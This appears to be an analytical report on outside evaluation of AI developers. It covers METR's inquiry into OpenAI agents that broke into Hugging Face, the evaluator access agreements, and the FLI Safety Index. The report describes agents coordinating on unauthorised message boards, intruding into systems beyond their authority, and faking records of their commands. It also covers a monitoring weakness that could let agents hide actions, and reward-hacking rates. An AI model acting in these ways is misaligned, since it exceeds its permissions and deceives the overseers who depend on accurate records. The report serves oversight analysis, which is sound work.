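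OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave them as 7 to 13 July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the period formally began on 26 June, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had gone on since May, or their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

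The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Nor could they search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data they wanted.

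OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total, after they identified gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete the material was, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. Without this check, they would have had to trust OpenAI's choice of transcripts.

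OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out, one of which concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of the GPT-5.6 Sol model, which Wijk and colleagues valued at roughly $400,000.

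### The limits of the inquiry

The investigators could not read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed.

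In about 7% of the transcripts used as evidence, agents had faked the record of some of their commands. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* called the use of Sol "laughably unacceptable" if the models really were scheming. Another reader agreed that the restrictions were surprising but pointed to the two return visits. The first commenter is right that this method would be unsafe against a model capable of coordinated deception. A model from another developer would have been a more independent analyst, but using it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor. Giving the investigators more time would have been simpler, because they could have read more of the transcripts themselves.

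METR and Redwood also ran a less publicised exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending a researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had access to internal code and documentation, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. The Hugging Face report at least let readers see where most of the important gaps were.

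### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, and Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face inquiry. Free Press Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organisation.

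On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day. The table compares their positions, as reported by The Indian Express (2026), Financial Express and Scripps News. The researchers' side includes their posts on X.

| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Managers objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, to how much Balesni talked to outside safety groups, and to Wang's access to an executive's inbox | All three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" |
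| Handling of information | They followed the procedures of the time, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material | An investigation found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter describes |
| Role of safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe their safety work was the real reason | The decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns |
| Effect on other staff | Former colleagues are afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allow | Critical debate happens every day, and the company forgives good-faith mistakes |
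| Outside evaluators | OpenAI must keep its promise to admit them | It was completing contracts with them |

Neither side has documented the central facts. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, which policy they broke or what the further breach of trust was. Korbak says his managers gave him no reasons in writing, so his account of the meeting depends on his word. He infers that safety concerns lay behind his dismissal. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she twice asked for that access to be removed, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake. Her requests should have left records that either side could use to support its account.

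The dismissals may have frightened OpenAI's remaining employees, even if the company had good grounds for them. Employees who can't tell which conversations with METR might get them fired will probably share less, even when evaluators need the information. Clear written rules would reduce this fear. OpenAI introduced some in November, but they also restrict whom evaluators can talk to.

### The September pledges

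On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access like that of its employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that also includes a promise of independent assessment.

OpenAI published its own requirements on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they consist of four areas and seven principles, one of which is allowing time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often grant such a delay because publicising an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. Without a deadline, though, this principle would let a company postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

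Negotiations over publication were difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. In NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

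### What Anthropic agreed

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team of six METR staff had begun work with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content.

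Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is more useful to evaluators than only permitting employees to answer questions, because evaluators often don't know what to ask.

Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. The letter from the dismissed OpenAI researchers warned of losing the ability to monitor advanced models. The exclusion of architecture could matter here because a model's architecture can make its reasoning harder to read. METR might notice this happening at Anthropic but be unable to explain why.

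METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

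### What OpenAI agreed

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether monitoring would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

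The fourth, Goodfire, will use interpretability tools to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Monitoring and correcting training is useful safety work, but it means Goodfire also helps develop the models it assesses.

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim that Apollo can't establish itself, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect on the assessment, but not the employee's account.

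| | Hugging Face inquiry | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Time inside | 6 days | Up to 3 weeks | No end date announced | 4 months |
| Contact with employees | Nine researchers | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Report, with redactions of non-public information | Broad summary | No approval needed | Two reports, with possible redactions |
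| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |

### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

The four agreements give less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff say to each other when no evaluator is present. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on the approved list.

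OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted that OpenAI had called METR's assignment less extensive than the assessment METR proposed in October. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's footnote supports this point.

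Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of evaluators but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. He thought OpenAI could plausibly say it had kept the weaker White House commitment. This reading seems right. Access to source code, training data and unreleased models goes well beyond an ordinary launch test, but being allowed to speak only to approved staff falls short of an employee's normal access.

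By December, Anthropic had one evaluator with employee-like access, and OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements. Google, Meta and xAI had promised outside assessment under the accord, but none of these contracts applies to them.

### A standards body without government oversight

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new body to set AI safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three want to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

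Common standards could fix some of the problems above by setting a minimum testing period, requiring companies to let evaluators disclose redactions, and limiting how long a developer can delay a report. Evaluators would no longer have to negotiate these terms with each company separately. But the developers would be writing rules for the people who are supposed to check them, and could settle on terms that suit all three. The body setting the standards would be more credible if evaluators could vote on its rules and it publicly named companies that broke them.

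### Testers without a contract

Some researchers test public models without any agreement with the developer. They may have to break the company's terms of use, for instance by trying to make a model give dangerous advice, and so risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which developers would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts or sue them for testing models in good faith.

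The companies' bug bounty rules give some idea of how close they come to meeting the proposal. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of those rules doesn't include the companies' views on the proposal.

| Developer | Terms for outside testers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private programme; participants sign a non-disclosure agreement but may say that they took part |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.5 biology programme covered all prompts, answers and findings with a non-disclosure agreement |
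| Google | Researchers decide when to publish but should give notice |
| Meta | Safe harbour for researchers who act in good faith and follow all the rules |
| xAI | Excludes model behaviour and AI safety; findings stay confidential until xAI closes the report |
| Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public programme identified |

Only Meta's entry includes a safe harbour. The other companies may offer legal protection elsewhere, and the lack of such a clause doesn't mean they would sue a researcher. Meta's protection applies only to researchers who follow its programme's rules, while Longpre's proposal would help those whose work falls outside any company programme. Google's terms are better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's for a researcher who wants to warn the public, because they let the researcher decide when to do so.

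### Access and independence

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the problem. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that writes a harsh report could lose its next invitation. Some evaluators have several clients, which helps. Apollo tested models for OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2026, so losing one company would not end its work.

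Outsiders can't easily tell from METR's reports whether a company's review has softened them. After OpenAI reviewed the assessment of GPT-5, METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators changed the tone after the company commented. These edits may simply have made the report fairer or clearer, but readers cannot compare the drafts. Publishing the company's comments with the final text, with secrets removed, would help readers judge the changes.

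Evaluators who stay outside avoid this pressure but miss a great deal. The monitoring pilot found several new weaknesses that researchers could not have found by using ChatGPT, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. The Hugging Face investigators substantially expanded and revised their report each time they went back. If they had had only the first two days and OpenAI's original selection of transcripts, their report would have been much less detailed, however independent they were.

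On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's new access, METR also published an uncomfortable assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of its models. NPR reported that the assessment had prompted concern and calls for regulation. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports under earlier terms, so the assessment doesn't prove that the new arrangement made the difference, but it suggests that a close relationship hasn't kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings.

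Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, though a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. Illinois's SB 315, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, would move somewhat closer to that model from 2028 by requiring large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The auditor would see unredacted documents, and could have no financial interest in the company or receive a fee that depended on the result. The developer would still hire the auditor. If a regulator chose the evaluators instead, they could publish a damaging report without depending on the company for their next assignment.

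## Scorecards and publication counts

Embedded evaluators work inside only one or two companies at a time, so people comparing developers mostly rely on published scorecards and counts of safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is the main scorecard for these nine developers and includes a count of their safety papers.

### How the index works

The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and its survey of the companies. It arranged this evidence in grading sheets and gave them to seven outside experts on AI research and policy.

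Reviewers gave each company one grade per domain, not one per indicator, and graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a grade for safety frameworks mainly on the thresholds, while another could base it mainly on who has the power to stop a release.

The institute then converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores, so every domain counts equally however many indicators it contains. If reviewers had weighted indicators equally within each domain, each of the four in existential safety would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing 1.7%. Technical safety research and support for outside researchers are both existential safety indicators,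 so together they would make up about 8%. The size of a company's safety staff is not an indicator.

| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
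| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The July edition appears to be the latest, but a new one may be due, since the previous winter edition came out on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

### Small differences in score

The letter grades seem to be rounded down, which can make a tiny change in score look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score went from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition to 2.28. Suppose five reviewers graded OpenAI in one domain. If one of them had given it a B instead of a C, its domain score would have risen by 0.2 and its overall score by about 0.03, enough to restore the C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

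Ranks can mislead even more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth this summer even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, the companies just above it in the winter, both fell below 0.9.

Larger gaps, such as Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta, are more meaningful because a single reviewer could hardly have produced them. Comparisons between the two editions are less reliable because the panel gained a member and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. DeepSeek's fall from 1.02 to 0.47 may partly reflect those changes.

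Reviewers also didn't always follow the written grading scale. It reserves an F for a company with "no credible framework", but Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one. The institute says reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. Staffing can therefore affect a grade even though no indicator covers it, and Alibaba got this credit without saying how many people are on its teams.

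### The count of safety papers

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are based on a list started by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices. His list ends in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to 31 May 2026 and searched for papers from the five companies he had not covered: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral.

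A paper qualifies if it could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from misaligned or misused AI. Qualifying topics include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, "unlearning" (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour). Research aimed mainly at making models more capable does not count, nor do papers on hallucinations (models' false statements) or model cards.

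"Plausibly helpful" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and a second group of people took over applying the rule in mid-2025. Without the 2025 papers, Google DeepMind would lead Anthropic by 31 papers to 26. Anthropic may have published much more in 2025, but differences in how the two groups searched for or judged papers could account for part of its lead.

The 2026 figures cover only five months. At the same pace, Anthropic would publish about 19 papers in the full year, Google DeepMind 17 and OpenAI 12. That would keep Anthropic at roughly its 2025 level and nearly double Google DeepMind's output. The counts are so small, though, that two or three papers held back until June would change these projections considerably.

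A company with no papers on the list may also still do safety research. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, but Z.ai has no papers on the list. Companies may describe safety methods in a new model's technical report, where they are easy to overlook, or not describe them at all. Excluding model cards affects the leaders too. A long safety report like Meta's on Muse Spark may take more work than several short papers.

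The count weights every paper equally and doesn't measure whether anyone has used the results. One member of the index's own review panel argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", and the index recommends that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as detection. A company could still raise its count by publishing more interpretability papers.

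### Why papers per employee can't be compared

The table divides each company's 2025 papers by the safety staff estimates given earlier, which may indicate whose researchers publish the most. The narrow staff figures come from the forum post on the size of the field. The broad figures are Glass.ai's count of 119 people for Anthropic and a total of 140 for Google DeepMind, which adds the responsibility team to the high estimate for its AGI safety staff.

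| Developer | Papers in 2025 | Narrow staff estimate | Papers per person | Broad staff estimate | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 119 | 0.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 30 | 0.30 | 140 | 0.06 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | None | – |
| Meta | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | None | – |

OpenAI ranks first on the narrow estimates, but the estimate of 15 people for its team is rough. If the team had 30, which is possible, OpenAI's figure would drop to 0.30, level with Google DeepMind and well behind Anthropic. Using the broad count instead of the narrow one cuts Anthropic's figure by two-thirds. The choice of staff estimate therefore matters more than any difference in how much the researchers publish. The estimates also come from different years.

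Papers, like people, are hard to assign to a single developer. Many have authors from several organisations, and the inclusion rule doesn't cover how to divide the credit. For instance, the study of Qwen discussed earlier had a Google DeepMind co-author, but counting it as Google's would credit the company with work done largely by outsiders. Anthropic's fellows also do research with its staff, so their papers could raise the company's total even though a strict count of employees would exclude the fellows.

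A high ratio wouldn't necessarily be good. A company could raise it by moving researchers from testing unreleased models, which produces confidential reports, to writing papers, or by dismissing safety staff who don't publish.

### Do the scorecards agree?

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, publishes its own ratings of developers' safety frameworks. These ratings can't serve as an independent check on the Future of Life Institute's framework grades, because the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's own panel did all the grading, so if both organisations ranked Anthropic first, that would show that two groups had formed similar opinions of the same material.

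The index also draws on work by other groups. AI Lab Watch supplied most of the list of papers, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who report concerns at AI companies, helped with the research on whistleblowing policies. Using specialists' work is sensible, but an error in one source can end up in several ratings, and matching rankings may rest on the same research.

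The papers also affect the grades directly. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They beat the other six in existential safety only because they had published more research and done more to support outside researchers. The evidence of that support is uneven, since it includes the Google fund known mainly from a third-party website. Citing both the paper count and the existential-safety grade in Anthropic's favour therefore counts some of the same research twice.

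The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more independent. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use it to score companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle, and DeepSeek scored low. Exame places Meta in the middle group too, but also lists it as an example of an open-weight developer with a low score.

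The two rankings are broadly similar in placing xAI and DeepSeek near the bottom, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they measure different things. The transparency index covers subjects such as training data and computing power, and a company can be open about both and still have weak safeguards. IBM's success in that index is weak evidence of safety, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade IBM. Both indexes also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, so they are likely to share a bias against secretive ones.

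The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added new indicators and rated several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't prove that any company became more secretive.

### How silence affects the grades

The ratings of whistleblowing policies show most clearly how the index treats missing information. The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points and gave a 0 wherever it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Mistral, which has not published its policy, averaged 0.5. Until Mistral published the policy, its score would be about the same whether the policy was as good as Anthropic's or much worse.

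Reviewers disagreed about how to treat such gaps. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there either. All three companies got an F. That grade is reasonable for accountability, because outsiders can't hold a company to rules they haven't seen, but it is a poor guide to how these companies treat employees who raise concerns.

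Answering the survey doesn't seem to have helped much by itself. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba did not, yet they scored within 0.01 points of each other. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the first edition for which it didn't answer, but not answering may have had little to do with the fall. The same period included the wave of sexual images made with Grok, which the reviewers criticised, and the departures of xAI's safety leaders.

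The domain for current harms relies less on what companies disclose. It includes results from benchmarks that outside researchers created, along with lawsuits and news reports. The order is different here:

| Developer | Current harms | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Z.ai | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | C- | D- |
| Meta | D- | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
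| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic still comes first, but Z.ai and Alibaba score almost as high as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and higher than Meta. Meta scored lower partly because of its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers said Alibaba had done better on benchmarks than they expected. These results suggest that the Chinese companies' low overall grades are due more to unpublished policies and missing frameworks than to how their models behave. The same explanation doesn't fit Mistral, whose models also did badly on the benchmarks.

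The institute acknowledges most of these problems. It says it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also warns that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, and that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights. The index could easily miss a change like Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which the company had not yet made public by early June.

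### An advocacy group as publisher

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and the index reflects some of its views. The indicators include whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement on banning superintelligence, whether it answered the institute's own survey, and how it has engaged with safety regulation. People who oppose a ban, or think a particular bill would do more harm than good, have no reason to count these indicators as evidence of safety.

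The effect on the scores is probably small. With equal weights, the indicator for the statement could add at most 0.07 points to an overall score. Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the statement, still got a D for information sharing. But Z.ai led Alibaba by only 0.01 points, so the endorsement could have decided fifth place.

The choice of reviewers matters more. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates for regulating AI, and David Krueger started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute quotes another reviewer, Stuart Russell, accusing companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". These reviewers are well qualified to read a safety framework, but a panel with more people who doubt extreme risks might have worried less about Mistral's lack of an existential-safety strategy and more about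 ordinary product harms.

The panel's attitude to pauses is the clearest example. The index treats weaker pledges to pause as backsliding and recommends that Anthropic reverse its change. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. One reviewer thought the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but the panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for frameworks. Disagreement over the pledge doesn't seem to have outweighed the rest of the assessment.

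The institute replies that the reviewers graded independently and had no conflicts of interest, though it acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It also publishes the evidence it gave them, which makes it easier for critics to dispute particular entries.

### Errors in the evidence

The published evidence contains visible mistakes. The survey asked companies whether the version of their latest model they released was the same one that went through the final safety tests. The answer in OpenAI's column is about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word, and OpenAI's real answer is missing. The reviewers received the survey results as well as the grading sheets, so if their copy had the same error, they may have thought OpenAI had modified its model after testing it.

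The text accompanying the results also lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but the table lists a C, which fits its score. A key finding states that no company exceeded a C- in existential safety, although the highest grade was a D+. Neither slip changes a score. A more serious problem is that the institute graded xAI on an outdated framework. The newer framework might have earned a higher or lower grade, so xAI's D for safety frameworks should carry less weight until the institute has assessed the newer one.

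These are a few errors in a very long document, and the institute invites corrections. They are still a good reason to check the original source before repeating a damaging claim about a company.

### Did better grades go with safer conduct?

The index stopped collecting evidence just before a series of serious incidents that summer, which provide a rough test of its grades. Anthropic, which ranked first, disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. The same month, agents from OpenAI, which ranked second, broke into Hugging Face. Someone who knew only these facts might conclude that high grades went with dangerous conduct.

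That conclusion would be wrong, or at least premature, because several things that earn a good grade also make incidents more likely to become public. Companies that test their models more will find more misbehaviour, and they earn credit on the index for both testing and reporting. Anthropic's three cases happened during cybersecurity tests. A developer that never runs such tests can't have an incident during one, but its models may be no safer.

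Suppose one company's agents take ten unauthorised actions in a year. It detects eight and reports them all. A second company's agents take thirty, of which it detects six and reports three. The public record would show eight incidents at the first company and three at the second, although the second actually had three times as many as the first. Outsiders could not correct for this without knowing how much each company monitors and how much of what it detects goes unreported.

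Developers can partly choose which incidents to report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. Laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to report only critical incidents. The Hugging Face attack was hard to conceal because it had a victim outside OpenAI, but there is no outside victim when an agent exceeds its authority only on its developer's own network.

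The companies also differ in how much opportunity their models have to cause incidents. A developer running thousands of capable agents at once will probably have more incidents, even with better safeguards, than one with a chatbot and a few experimental agents. A fair comparison would use a rate, such as unauthorised actions per million hours of agent activity. That would require the companies to publish how much they use their agents, as well as what went wrong.

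The index had recorded one earlier case, at Alibaba, in which a model acted as an agent without permission. Reviewers credited the company with handling it properly. Reported cases therefore exist at both ends of the ranking, but there are too few to show a pattern.

The reviewers' written comments proved more useful than their grades. OpenAI led the risk-assessment domain with a C+, largely for the range of its tests and outside testers. But the index also warned that OpenAI should assess the risks of broad internal use before that use begins. The warning turned out to matter because the main model in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

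The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called this the index's central contradiction. Amodei said that he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, and that such a use would not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

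If the link is real, Anthropic's first place should offer little reassurance. With equal weights, military use would make up less than 2% of the overall score, so the company would have stayed first even with the worst possible mark. Reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral have also sought defence partnerships. The grades therefore can't be used to compare the companies on military work.

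### Testing every model the same way

The best way round the problem of disclosure is for an outsider to give every model the same tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a tracker in December 2026 that does this with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results for reward hacking:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
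|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and one from Z.ai was among the worst. These rankings fit the index fairly well, except for Google's. However, Flash is one of Google's lighter models, and iAfrica doesn't report how Gemini 4 Argon did on the same test. Google's strongest models came first in resisting prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open-weight models.

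The tracker also has limits. Its reward hacking figures cover only 25 scenarios, and models may detect that they are being tested, as Muse Spark did. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI before release and has developed new benchmarks with Nvidia. The models in the tracker are also several months newer than those in the index, so OpenAI's result may reflect changes it made after the summer.

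The institute's index is useful mainly for judging whether a developer has published its rules and let outsiders examine its work. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out, the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A business choosing a model for its own agents would learn more from Gray Swan's results.
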